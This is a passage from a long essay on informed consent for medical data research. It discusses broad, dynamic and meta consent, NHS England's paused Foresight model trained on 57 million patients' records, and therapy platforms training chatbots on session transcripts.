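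Froomkin expected researchers to make the problem worse by linking patients' records to other data, such as smartwatch readings or social media posts, which companies often collect with little or no consent. He thought broad consent was a "work-around" that "makes a mockery of informed consent". The regulators had once intended to publish a standard consent form, but they left institutions to write their own (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2017). Froomkin wrote that the result is a form covering as many uses as the researchers' lawyers can fit in.

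If people control their data through consent, but cannot give informed consent to open-ended analysis, they can keep control only by not sharing the data. Froomkin drew this conclusion, much as he had in 2000. A patient can refuse to join a study, but she has little choice about the medical record that researchers want to use.

### Unknown answers and unknown questions

The weakest step is the claim that neither side knows what they are agreeing to, because it confuses not knowing what researchers will find with not knowing what they will investigate. A woman who joins a trial of a blood-pressure drug does not know whether the drug works, and neither does her doctor, or the trial would be unnecessary. Nobody thinks this prevents her from giving informed consent, since she knows which question the researchers are asking and roughly what the possible answers are.

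In open-ended analysis, the research question is also unknown. Suppose she shares her list of prescriptions, and a program finds that people who refill certain medicines late tend to develop Parkinson's disease. She agreed to share only the list, but somebody can now estimate her risk of the disease. In *Derived Data*, Yuan calls such information derived data and argues that people cannot reasonably consent to the use of data they do not know exists. Froomkin's argument is strong here and fits his definition of privacy well, because someone has acquired information about her that she never released.

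But the program has not learned anything about her until someone applies the pattern to her record. Researchers could promise never to do this, and she could understand the promise without knowing any of the patterns. She can also know who will hold the data, whether they will sell it, and whether they may link it to her phone. So a person can control much of what happens to her record even when nobody can predict what the analysis will find. Froomkin's argument is strong against a form that leaves these matters open, and much weaker against one that settles them.

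### Agreeing to uncertainty

A defender of broad consent could go further and say that people can knowingly accept uncertainty. A woman who gives her sister authority over her medical care if she falls into a coma doesn't know what her sister will decide, but her consent is valid because she knows she is handing over the decision. On this view, broad consent is informed because participants are warned that they might have refused some of the studies.

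This is a good reply to the claim that consent is *impossible*. But the sister has to decide as the patient would have wanted, and the patient can take the authority back on waking. Under broad consent, nobody asks whether this particular donor would mind a study. If the board finds that a study of contraception falls within "research on women's health", the study goes ahead even if the donor, like the woman whose prescription helped to sell the pill, objects to contraception. Froomkin made the related point that protecting people from exposure would not answer their moral objections to particular research. On Menges's account of source control, this is roughly where the study would infringe her privacy, provided the information reaches someone, because it would conflict with a stable desire of hers, whatever she signed.

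Many people seem willing to let others decide how their data are used. Hundreds of thousands have joined All of Us, a federal programme that collects samples and records for unspecified analyses. UK Biobank, which holds samples and data from about half a million volunteers, gets permission to use their medical records for health research even after they lose capacity or die. These people wanted to help, and it would be patronising to say that none of them understood the offer. But they volunteered for research, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary patients want, and joining on these terms does not show that they would have turned down more specific choices.

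Froomkin was less patient with the argument that "data saves lives", answering that even if this is as true as its defenders say, the weaker rule will do damage outside publicly funded health research. That does not answer the argument within health research, where the benefits may be very large. If enough lives are at stake, researchers may be justified in using records without permission, but the justification is then the benefit, and it would be more candid to say so than to call a signature on a vague form informed consent. The training of an English model called Foresight raises the question of whether research on health records needs consent at all.

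*How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, an article in the Yale Law Journal's *Law and Technology* collection, rejects the starting point, calling consent for each use of data unprincipled, and utterly impractical in the era of AI. Such consent is impractical, but some ways of asking for it are much less burdensome than others.

### One record and four kinds of consent

Suppose Anna, aged 25, gives a blood sample and access to her hospital record for a diabetes study. Four years later, a university team wants to train a program on the records to predict heart disease. By the time she is 34, her record describes treatment for alcohol dependence, and a drug company wants to search it for any useful pattern.

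Under *specific consent*, researchers ask a patient's permission for each study. Under *broad consent*, they ask once, at the start. *Dynamic consent*, which Jane Kaye and colleagues at Oxford promoted in the 2010s, gives her an online account where she hears about new projects and can change her choices at any time. *Meta consent*, proposed by the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, lets her decide in advance how researchers should ask. She might give universities broad consent, require companies to ask each time, and keep any notes on addiction out of research.

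| Model | What Anna decides at 25 | Heart-disease program | Drug company's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Whether to join the diabetes study | Researchers ask her | The company asks her |
| Broad | Which general types of research to allow | Goes ahead if the form covers it | Goes ahead if the form covers it |
| Dynamic | Her first settings, which she can change | She hears about it and can refuse | She hears about it and can refuse |
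| Meta | How each type of researcher should ask | Goes ahead under her broad consent | The company asks, and cannot have the addiction notes |

None of the four kinds of consent lets Anna know what the drug company will find. But three of them give her some say over its search after her record has become much more sensitive, whereas under broad consent she has to remember a form she signed nine years earlier. Meta consent also addresses the point about delegation, since it lets people delegate the decisions they do not want to make and keep the others.

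Froomkin acknowledged a drawback to asking more often. People ignore most notices, and they ignore more of them as requests multiply. If Anna gets forty messages a year from her online account, she will probably start approving them without reading them, and her consent will be no better informed than under the broad form. Meta consent reduces the number of messages but relies on categories she chose at 25, so it works only if somebody prompts her to review them.

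Once the university has trained its heart-disease program, no way of asking for Anna's consent gives her much control, because the effect of her record on the program's parameters is so hard to undo. If she doesn't want her record used for AI training, she has to refuse beforehand.

American researchers can avoid all four models by removing Anna's identifiers, unless an earlier consent form said they would not. If Anna refuses broad consent, the board cannot later waive consent for her identifiable record. This protects her only if someone has asked her for broad consent. The rule therefore gives hospitals a reason not to ask, because each refusal rules out a waiver that might otherwise have been possible.

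### Should consent expire?

Froomkin thought there were good reasons for consent to lapse after a time. Technology changes in ways nobody can foresee, and hardly anyone twenty years earlier had predicted big data.

In *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) gave a different reason, which is that people change. In an example much like theirs, Anna, a healthy 25-year-old, sees little risk in opening her future records to researchers, and later has a mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection. Codes of research ethics let her withdraw, but few people remember decades later that they consented. Rothstein and his colleagues proposed that American health privacy rules limit access to a person's future identifiable records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again.

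Researchers would lose touch with some donors, and others would say no. Rothstein and his co-authors replied that the samples and earlier records of missing donors would remain available, so the research would lose only new information. This makes their proposal easier to accept than a full expiry, but also narrower. It would stop records of Anna's alcohol treatment from reaching researchers after her permission ran out, but it would not prevent unforeseen uses of the records they already held, which was Froomkin's concern.

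Froomkin feared that the same lack of knowledge would undermine consent under the GDPR. This is less of a problem for European law than he suggested, because it allows research on health data on grounds other than consent. European regulators have said that researchers who do rely on consent cannot ask for permission covering any unspecified future research. The European Health Data Space, a new EU regulation on electronic health records, limits permits for secondary use to ten years, with a possible extension of ten more. But the limit applies to the researchers and does not require anyone to contact the patient again.

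### DNA and the meaning of "de-identified"

Froomkin also objected that the revised rule lets researchers store and reuse samples as de-identified even though they contain DNA. DNA is even harder to keep anonymous than the hospital records from which Sweeney identified Governor Weld, because a donor cannot change it and shares much of it with relatives. In April 2018, Californian police announced that they had traced a suspected serial killer through distant relatives whose DNA profiles were on a genealogy website, although he had not uploaded his own. By uploading a profile, a donor's cousin could likewise make the donor easier to identify without either of them knowing.

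The rule partly addresses this by requiring regulators to re-examine what counts as identifiable every four years and assess which technologies can identify people from their samples. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators already doubt the current definition because AI and other tools are making re-identification easier. A review every four years suits slowly changing technology better than fast-changing technology, and it does not retrieve samples that researchers have already shared.

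Still, a donor whom nobody has identified may be able to complain only about the risk of being identified, as with the unopened files on the medical server.

### Will the weaker rule spread?

Froomkin called the old rule the closest thing to a "gold standard" of consent. He predicted that lowering that standard would lower expectations for home genetic tests, sensors in public places and research on social media, where the Common Rule usually does not apply.

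This is the least certain part of his argument. He also said that the Common Rule usually put private industry to shame, which suggests that companies had been ignoring its high standard for years. If the rule had not led them to raise their own standards, it is not obvious why weakening it would lead them to lower them. A more plausible version is that reformers lose an example to cite. Before 2019 they could tell a DNA-testing company that hospitals had to explain each study, and the company can now point to broad consent. How much that matters depends on whether the example had ever persuaded anyone.

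### The rule in 2026

The 2019 version of the rule was still in force in April 2026, when the Congressional Research Service suggested that policymakers might consider whether it gives enough protection when developers use identifiable information to build AI, and whether it should apply to that work. It often does not apply, because secondary research on identifiable records that HIPAA already regulates is exempt. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records will therefore usually follow HIPAA instead, which also allows a board to waive the patients' authorisation.

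The government wants to loosen the rule further. HHS said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering a revision that would reduce the burden on researchers and exempt more types of low-risk research. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article sharply critical of the administration, Gill (2026) reported on 20 September that officials were still writing the proposed rule. She quoted an agenda entry in which they said they wanted to direct protection towards high-risk activities.

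The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has moved the other way on access to data. NIH (2025) proposed changes to its data-sharing policies in December 2025. Under the draft, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics, certain types of human data would generally go only to approved users. Institutions could share them openly in limited cases, such as when the donors' consent allows it and the risk is very low. Restricting access would make re-identification less likely, but it would give donors no more say over which studies the approved users carry out.

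## NHS records used to train the Foresight model

Froomkin doubted that anyone could give informed consent to an open-ended analysis of their records. Researchers in England carried out such an analysis to train Foresight, an AI model that predicts medical events. They used the records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population, without asking any of them. Doctors' organisations objected, and in June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service, paused the project.

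The researchers never had the patients' names, and according to NHS England, the records stayed on its own secure system. No leak has come to light, and no doctor has treated anyone differently because of the model. If people have grounds for complaint only when they are harmed, these patients seem to have none.

### What the researchers built

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight. According to King's College London, they tested an earlier version at two NHS trusts, where it forecast patients' disorders, symptoms, medicines and procedures. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that they had more than 10 billion medical events from November 2018 to December 2023 for the national version, or about 175 per person.

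The researchers treated each patient's record as a chronological list of events. A list might include a diagnosis of high blood pressure, a prescription, a Covid vaccination and an emergency admission with chest pain. They trained the model to predict the next event on each list from the events before it. In May 2025 they announced that the model might predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses for groups of patients early enough to prevent some of them, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

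The Foresight team worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can analyse records but cannot take them away. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power. NHS England says neither company could see the data or the model.

The records were de-identified only in a limited sense. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, explains that NHS England replaces each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The dates on which a mother of three gave birth are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knew those dates and could search the data would find every other diagnosis under the same code. The ICO's guidance still treats such data as personal.

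This is a weakness, but someone could exploit it only by getting into the secure system and breaking its rules. The campaigners also complained that the researchers had not worked out how to show that the model contained no patient data. That would matter much more if anyone wanted to move the model out of the secure system.

### A permission for Covid research

Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors nearly everyone in England is registered with. In 2020 the NHS began collecting patients' coded GP histories, only for Covid planning and research. It left out patients who had told their GP practice not to share their records outside the practice.

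The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), obtained the data for a project on Covid and heart disease. That project grew to include more than a hundred smaller ones, which the centre's own board approved. Foresight, which began in 2023, was one of them. Independent advisers and GP representatives normally review requests for GP data. medConfidential searched the minutes of both groups and found no sign that either had considered Foresight.

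Whether Foresight counted as Covid research is debatable. *CCU078*, HDR UK's register entry for the project, describes a model of what happened to patients "across the COVID-19 pandemic" and notes that the NHS had needed to know whom to vaccinate first. NHS England listed uses beyond Covid only as a future aim. But the May 2025 announcement was mostly about prevention and heart attacks.

The rule was also a poor fit for this kind of model. In an ordinary study of whether vaccination prevents strokes, researchers use the records to answer that question, and the answer is of little use for anything else. The Foresight team trained a model on every type of event in the data to predict who would fall seriously ill after Covid, and the model could then predict dementia or diabetes just as easily. A Covid-only rule can limit what people ask the finished model, but by then it has already been trained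 on the records.

### The pause and what followed

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that anyone was training an AI model on the Covid data. RCGP (2025) pointed out that GPs are the data controllers for their patients' records, and so legally responsible for how others use them. It said patients need to trust that nobody is using their data "beyond what they've given permission for". A joint committee of the two bodies asked NHS England to stop and to report itself to the ICO. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, NHS England defended its safeguards but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

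That same month, NHS England stopped letting the centre approve its own projects. It sent the projects still awaiting approval to its independent advisers, who at first declined to support most of them.

The ICO looked into the matter, but its conclusions are hard to check because it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is very hostile to the people involved, reports that the ICO held NHS England responsible for the decisions and accepted its view that this was a Covid project. The same post quotes a paper that the researchers put online in August 2026. When they lost access, they had trained several versions of the model, tested its predictions of Covid outcomes and begun to measure their accuracy, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the system.

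The project was still on hold in 2026, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that nobody has submitted it for the approval it lacked. So Foresight has not helped any patients yet either. In its complaint, medConfidential conceded that the team could have done the project safely and under the agreed rules. It objected mainly to how the decision was made, and would have done so even if the model had worked perfectly.

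In February 2026 the health secretary directed NHS England to share the GP data for research beyond Covid (NHS England, 2026). A notice to patients limits this to people who have given explicit consent, or for whom someone else has given it (NHS England, 2026). The new rules suit studies with volunteers, such as UK Biobank, but would not have covered Foresight, because they do not allow training a model on the whole population's data.

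### The duty of easy rescue

Well before Foresight, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) gave a well-known defence of using records without consent in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*. They began with Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because he would only get his clothes muddy. From this they drew a duty of easy rescue, which requires a person to act when doing so burdens them little and benefits someone else greatly.

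They thought people could also have this duty collectively. If we could end a blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood, then each of us should, even though no single vial would save anyone. In their view, patients who share records are in a similar position, and sharing is even easier because they do not have to do anything. The main downside is a slightly higher risk that someone will steal or lose the records.

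To estimate that risk, they used an American government list of breaches that each affected at least 500 people. Between the end of 2009 and April 2016, healthcare providers reported an average of 68,735 breached records a year, or about one record for every 5,000 Americans (0.02 per cent). Road accidents injure about 0.7 per cent of Americans a year. Porsdam Mann and his colleagues stressed that their breach figure was very rough, that few of the breaches came from research, and that many breaches harm nobody.

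The figure leaves out the companies that manage data for healthcare providers, which accounted for most of the breached records. Including them raises the average to over a million a year, or about one person in 300. The three authors excluded these companies because they do no research and would have held the records anyway. That was a fair reason for the studies they had in mind, but it is less so for training a large AI model, which may need an outside company's computers, as Foresight did. Still, one in 300 is lower than the risk of injury on the roads, so the correction does not defeat their argument.

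A bigger difficulty is that the estimate measures only the risk of a leak. Foresight's critics worried about leaks too, but their main complaint was that researchers had used the records for something nobody had agreed to. If no record ever leaks, the estimated cost is zero, however many patients would have refused the use. Because the estimate assumes that risk is what matters, it cannot show that patients have no complaint about the use itself.

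The pond example also concerns only what the passer-by ought to do, not what other people may do with his belongings. Suppose you ought to lend your boat to a rescue team. If a child is drowning, the team may take the boat without asking. If they want it for a training exercise next spring, they should ask you, even if you would be wrong to refuse. In March 2020 the NHS arguably faced an emergency like the drowning. The Foresight team started work in 2023 and announced the model in 2025, so there was time to tell people.

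Porsdam Mann and his colleagues concluded that ethics committees should by default allow low-risk research on records without consent. Where the risk is higher, as in studies of rare diseases or mental health, they said researchers should ask for consent if they can, and go ahead without it only if the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm. They also proposed a public fund to compensate anyone harmed by a breach.

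Foresight's records covered rare diseases and mental illness, but the team worked in the kind of secure facility that the three authors thought could make such research low-risk, so the project would probably have passed their test. It would have done worse on their recommendation to explain such research to the public. They had seen what happened to care.data, an earlier plan to collect GP records across England. The NHS publicised it mainly through a leaflet, which fewer than a third of households remembered receiving, and had to suspend the programme after patients and doctors objected.

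### Consent bias

The other main argument in the 2016 paper is that asking for consent can make research findings wrong through consent bias. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, so results from the first group may not hold for everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people take a drug, of whom 100 have kidney disease. The drug causes a bad reaction in 30 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900, so the true rate is 4.8 per cent. Researchers ask everyone for permission to look at their records. Half of the patients without kidney disease agree, but only a fifth of those with it do. The researchers get 470 records, which include 15 reactions, and conclude that the rate is 3.2 per cent, so a doctor who relies on their result will think the drug is safer than it is.

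Porsdam Mann and his colleagues cited a review of 17 studies in which people who consented differed from those who did not in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but in no consistent direction. In a later review, only about half of patients consented. When Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70 per cent, and research using the registry stopped.

Researchers can sometimes correct for this. If they know that a tenth of the people taking the drug have kidney disease, they can give those patients' records more weight and get back to 4.8 per cent. They cannot do this if people refuse for reasons the researchers cannot see. For example, patients who had a bad reaction may be angrier and refuse more often.

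Song (2024), in *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, argued that requiring consent can be unfair to groups that have reason to distrust medicine. Their members are less likely to consent, so researchers learn least about them and they benefit least from the results. Newer ways of asking for consent may not help. Dynamic consent, for instance, depends on online accounts that some patients find hard to use. NHS England made a similar case for Foresight, saying that data on the whole population would let the team study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets often miss.

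This is a serious argument against asking each patient to opt in, but a much weaker one against letting patients opt out. Suppose the researchers in the example use every record unless the patient objects, and 10 of the kidney patients and 50 of the others object. The researchers then have 940 records with about 44 reactions, a rate of 4.7 per cent. The estimate is still biased, but few doctors would prescribe differently because of it.

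### Ploug's reply

Ploug, who proposed meta consent with Søren Holm, disputes the 2016 paper point by point in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020). He first objects that the duty Porsdam Mann and his colleagues define is not a duty of rescue, because it would require a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child happily bathing in the pond, if the child would enjoy it enough and the toy were cheap. A real duty of rescue is a duty to prevent harm, and a study of records may find nothing new or never reach a clinic, as is true of Foresight so far.

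This objection is clever but not very strong, since most medical research aims to prevent illness, and a small chance of helping millions of people is worth a lot. Ploug's next point is better. The duty to save the child in front of you is *perfect*, meaning that it specifies exactly what you owe and to whom, while the duty to help people in general is *imperfect*, meaning that you can choose how to help. A woman who gives blood every few months and volunteers for drug trials has not obviously failed in any duty if she keeps her records out of research.

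Ploug then argued that the harm to patients goes far beyond the risk of a leak. In the studies he cites, 68 to 82 per cent of people worry about the privacy and security of their health records, or about how the health system exchanges them, and 66 per cent in one study worried about sharing for research. Between 12 and 15 per cent worry enough to keep information from the people treating them. A patient who hides her drinking may get the wrong drug, and her record will also mislead researchers.

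Porsdam Mann and his colleagues report that about one patient in six hides information, avoids care or does something similar to protect their privacy, and Ploug accepts this figure or something close to it. Porsdam Mann and his colleagues see it as a reason for confidentiality and public education, while Ploug sees it as a reason for consent. But the surveys were about health records in general, so they do not show how many of these patients would be more open with their doctors if researchers had to ask first.

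This harm also depends on patients finding out. Few of the people in Foresight's data had heard of it before May 2025, so few could have hidden anything because of it. If only this kind of harm mattered ethically, it would be best to train the model without telling patients.

Ploug also lists harms that research can do without any breach of privacy. He describes a study which put the extra cost to society of an obese person at about €1,400 a year. Such a finding may add to prejudice and encourage people to see meals as a medical problem. Consent gives an individual very little protection against this, because an obese man who refuses to take part will still face the prejudice when the study is published. Ploug answers that patients who foresee such effects can refuse, speak out and encourage others to refuse. That is possible, but it makes consent more a way to influence research collectively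 than a way for individuals to protect themselves.

Most of Ploug's paper answers the claim that "it does no harm" by pointing to more harms. This accepts his opponents' view that harm is what matters and disputes only how much there is. His second argument, which does not depend on harm, answers the objection that the state already makes us contribute to things through taxes. Ploug replies that money is impersonal and nobody can trace a particular taxpayer's pounds to a particular result, whereas health data describe the person who gives them and feed directly into a particular study. He concludes that giving data is more like taking part in the study, so the giver is more responsible for the outcome and should choose what the data are used for.

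He adds in his conclusion that consent lets people act on their own values, and that an ethics committee cannot do this for them because it does not know their values. This is close to the control account. It also more fully addresses the objection of the patient who thought contraception was a sin and did not want her prescription data to help sell the pill. Her complaint resembles a taxpayer's objection to a war, but Ploug would say hers is stronger.

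Ploug's argument works best for small studies with a definite purpose. Foresight was trained on 57 million records, so one patient's contribution is tiny, and nobody could trace it to any particular prediction. In that respect, giving data to Foresight is rather like paying tax. Unlike tax money, though, the data are about the patient, and Ploug's argument has to rely more on that difference here than it does for small studies.

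### What the patients were still owed

If doctors use Foresight to prevent thousands of heart attacks, the researchers may have been justified in using the records without asking patients. If only harm matters, no further moral question remains, because nobody lost anything and many people gained.

Someone who believes in harmless wrongs can agree that the benefit justified the project and still think that the patients are owed something. The woman who took her neighbour's adrenaline pen to save a child acted well, but she still owes him an explanation and a new pen. Porsdam Mann and his colleagues leave room for this view, perhaps without meaning to. They wrote that the duty of easy rescue can *override* the duties of confidentiality and respect for autonomy, and an overridden duty does not simply disappear. Yet they would compensate only people harmed by a breach. Savulescu's later paper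 with Persson leaves less room for this view, because if there is no right to privacy, the project cannot have infringed one.

The most obvious thing the patients could be owed is notice. NHS England could have told them through the NHS App what the researchers planned, why, and under whose authority. Notice would alarm some patients, and some might then tell their doctors less. But a patient who can opt out of research does not need to lie to her GP to keep information out of it. That is a good reason to offer an opt-out with the notice, and to do so before training, because afterwards NHS England could remove a record's effect only by retraining the model.

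The NHS already thanks people for contributions of this sort. Blood donors in England get a text message telling them which hospital received their blood. The message costs almost nothing and treats the donor as someone who gave something. A patient whose record helped train a model has also given something, but she did not choose to, so a message to her would have to be partly an apology.

The last possibility is a share of the benefit. Under Price and Cohen's principle of reciprocity, using patients' data without consent is more appropriate the more those patients benefit. This principle suits Foresight better than the Chicago transfer. In Chicago, the hospital got a licence to use the software, but a former patient who had moved away got nothing. Foresight's data came from nearly everyone in England, and if the model works, the NHS could use it to treat mostly the same people.

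The people whose records trained Foresight would not be exactly the same as the people who benefit from it. The data include people who died during the pandemic, who can receive nothing in return unless we count benefits to their families. Patients with very rare diseases might give up the most privacy, because they are the easiest to identify, and gain the least, because a model learns little from a handful of cases. If a company later sold the model to hospitals abroad, the NHS would need a share of the income, or free use, for the exchange to remain fair.

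Reciprocity also cannot replace giving patients a say in how their data is used. A patient who objects to AI in medicine does not want the benefit, so offering her a share of it does not answer her complaint. Foresight has produced no benefit so far, so its defenders have to rely on the benefit people could reasonably have expected in 2023. Relying on expected benefit is normal for research, but it makes telling patients about the project more important. A patient may owe it to others to share her data only if the project is likely to help them, and she cannot judge that if she has never heard of it.

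### The NHS opt-out and the European Health Data Space

Since 2018, patients in England have been able to register a national data opt-out, which is meant to keep their confidential information out of research and planning. About one in twenty has done so, and Foresight might be expected to exclude their records.

If medConfidential is right, the national opt-out did not keep patients' records out of Foresight's training data. The opt-out did not apply to data used for pandemic purposes, which the campaigners accept was legitimate in an emergency. By their account, it also does not apply to data that NHS England regards as anonymous, including records in which a code replaces the patient's identifying details. Only the separate objection that patients can lodge with their GP practice had any effect, and it covers only the GP record. A woman who had made both objections might reasonably think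 that she had refused this kind of research altogether, but NHS England could still have had her hospital records.

Most of the rules on secondary use in the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, apply from March 2029. A university or company that wants health data will apply to a national body for a permit, limited to ten years, and will work on the data in a secure system much like NHS England's. Training AI is a permitted purpose. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to make decisions against people, such as refusing them insurance.

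Nobody will ask patients for consent under this system either, but anyone may opt out at any time without giving a reason. The opt-out covers coded records as long as a person's data can still be identified. A French team training its own version of Foresight would have to exclude anyone who had opted out before it got its permit.

The opt-out has two exceptions. A country can pass a law that lets public bodies, or those working for them, use the records of people who have opted out, if the purpose is important enough and they cannot get the data in time by other means. An opt-out also does not affect permits the national body has already granted, so a patient who objects in 2031 cannot withdraw her record from a project that started in 2030.

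The European version is better on the point that mattered most for Foresight, because a refusal still counts when a patient's name has been replaced with a code. One advantage of the English system has been that GPs control their own patients' records and can object on their behalf, as they did in 2025. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a London GP in training, worried that control was about to pass from clinicians to politicians. The government's Health Bill would move NHS England's data functions to the health secretary, according to the health department's fact sheet *Health Bill* (DHSC, 2026). GPs may object for reasons of their own, but without them, quite likely nobody would have asked who had approved Foresight.

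### What patients will accept

Porsdam Mann and his colleagues cited a 2013 review in which 11 of 13 studies found that people had little understanding of how their medical data was used. People generally wanted to be asked, but became more favourable once someone explained the research and its benefits. Ploug cited an American survey about a national biobank, in which 75 per cent agreed that giving consent for each use would increase their trust. Neither finding shows how many people would refuse if asked.

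Opinions about companies are more divided. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, 54 per cent of British adults supported commercial organisations doing health research with anonymised data, and 26 per cent were opposed. People in the accompanying discussion groups wanted a clear public benefit and were most hostile to insurers and marketing companies. The European rules match these views fairly closely, but the survey is ten years old and predates models like Foresight.

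Surveys like these can help a government judge what the public will tolerate, but they cannot show that nobody is wronged. If 54 per cent of patients are happy for a company to use their records, that does not give it permission to use the records of the other 46 per cent. An opt-out deals with this better than a poll, because each person's answer applies to her own record.

Opt-outs may be more informative than polls about how patients view data sharing. The health minister James Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that supplies software to the NHS, was leading patients to opt out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. That is about one person in a thousand, too few to bias many studies. But hospitals use Palantir's software largely to run their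 own services, which the national opt-out does not cover. Many of these patients may therefore have withdrawn their records from medical research unrelated to Palantir, while the company's software continued to handle them.

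## Therapy transcripts used to train chatbots

The Foresight team trained its model on coded events such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Online therapy companies often hold full transcripts of their patients' sessions, which are more revealing, and some use them to build chatbots.

Lyra Health, an American company, provides therapy and coaching that employers pay for. In October 2025 it launched an AI chat service for people with problems such as burnout, poor sleep and stress. According to *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026), the news site STAT reported that Lyra was using de-identified therapy transcripts to develop the chatbot. In its launch statement, Lyra Health (2025) said it had built the service on more than a decade of experience serving 20 million people, but did not say what data it had used for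 training.

Lyra Health is more open in its paperwork. It tells users in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that it will use de-identified information for machine learning to improve its services. Under its *Consent For Treatment*, the therapist asks at the start of each session whether she may record it. If the patient agrees, software drafts the therapist's note, and the company may also use the session to develop its AI tools. Lyra deletes the video after two weeks but may keep a de-identified transcript. Patients can refuse, and Lyra says that refusing will not affect their care.

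Talkspace lets people exchange messages with a therapist. Its chief executive told investors that it held 140 million messages and that the data had helped train a "therapy companion" chatbot, according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. Users in the European Union can opt out of some kinds of processing, but Americans can only ask Talkspace to delete their data.

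Companies differ on whether they train AI on therapy data. Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and healthcare provider, says it does not train AI on the data it collects, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). The maker of Berries, a program that drafts therapists' notes, also told NPR that it does not train on therapy sessions (Michigan Public, 2026). Other note-taking firms have terms that let them sell therapy records and use them to train other AI products, according to Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025).

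### Clicking "I agree"

Larrauri and his co-authors distinguish three ways an organisation can gain use of a patient's data. *Informed consent* to research requires researchers to explain the study to people who can understand it and are free to refuse. *Authorised secondary use* needs no permission from the patient, because the law lets the holder reuse the data after de-identifying it, or after an ethics board waives consent. *Contractual assent* means clicking "I agree" to terms that few people read. Larrauri and his co-authors think mental health platforms rely mostly on contractual assent, which they consider the weakest of the three. Citing Froomkin, they say it often leaves people to choose between giving open-ended permission and refusing.

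They contrast this with the training of human therapists. Supervisors usually record a session for this purpose less than once a year. The patient signs a separate form and can change her mind at any time. A digital platform can record every session.

A company may rely on more than one of these routes. Lyra asks for permission to record, but it also de-identifies the transcripts, and HIPAA does not protect health information that has been de-identified to the required standard. The special federal rules on addiction treatment records also stop applying at that point, as Lyra tells its patients. So the law may give a patient little say over a transcript once Lyra has de-identified it.

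Larrauri and colleagues also say that people who depend on a platform like Lyra through their employer must accept the terms or forgo care. That is too strong for the recordings, since Lyra promises the same care to patients who refuse. But their worry has some basis, because a patient who wants her therapist to have an accurate note must also agree to AI development, and she has to give her answer to her own therapist, whom she may not want to disappoint. Lyra's policy on de-identified information also covers more than recordings. Lyra Health's *HIPAA Notice* (2025) says the company can use or share patients' information for health research if their employer has allowed it, perhaps without the patients' own permission.

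### Applying Froomkin's definition

Froomkin's definition, which covers the acquisition and release of information but not its use, fits Lyra's recordings better than one might expect. A therapist in an office usually writes down only a few sentences about each session. If she records it instead, she acquires every word, much as Froomkin's security camera is more intrusive if someone archives the tapes.

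Talkspace is a harder case because its patients type their messages, so the company has every word from the start. Suppose a woman wrote to her therapist in 2019 that she was afraid of hurting her new baby, and six years later the company uses her message to train a chatbot on its own computers. It acquires no new information from her and releases none about her. Under a literal reading of Froomkin's definition, her informational privacy is unaffected, yet many patients would object to this use of their messages.

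Sharing a transcript within a business can count as releasing it. Lyra's therapists, for instance, work through a clinical practice that is legally separate from the technology company, so the practice releases a transcript if it gives it to the technology company. But a patient would hardly think that her complaint depended on the legal structure of the business.

### Control over use

The most direct solution is to extend the definition to cover how information is used, as Westin did in 2003. Price and Cohen also say the loss of control concerns both who gets a person's data and "for what purpose". On this view, a company that trains a chatbot on a patient's messages without permission infringes her privacy.

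But people use what they know about others all the time. Suppose a patient tells his therapist that counting the carriages calms him when he panics on railway platforms, and she later suggests it to another patient. She has used his information to help someone else without asking him, but few people would think she had infringed his privacy. Talkspace could say that its chatbot learns from patients in the same way.

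The patient chose to tell this therapist, who will forget most of the details and can judge which of them would embarrass him. A chatbot may talk to millions of people, and its owner profits from every conversation. These differences affect what the patient expected and how risky the use is, but they do not show that he should control every use. A sensible rule would give patients control only over uses that they could not reasonably have expected. The norms of therapy would largely determine which uses those are, as norms did for the man with pneumonia at the Royal Free.

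The other repair gives patients control over the terms on which they released their words. It works well if those terms are what the patient understood when she wrote to her therapist, but badly if they are what she accepted with a click, because Talkspace discloses in its privacy policy that it uses communications to "develop new products". A control theorist should probably choose what she understood, since a click is poor evidence that she made any decision about chatbots. A company would then find it hard to know what its patients have agreed to unless it asks them directly.

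### Confidentiality and broken promises

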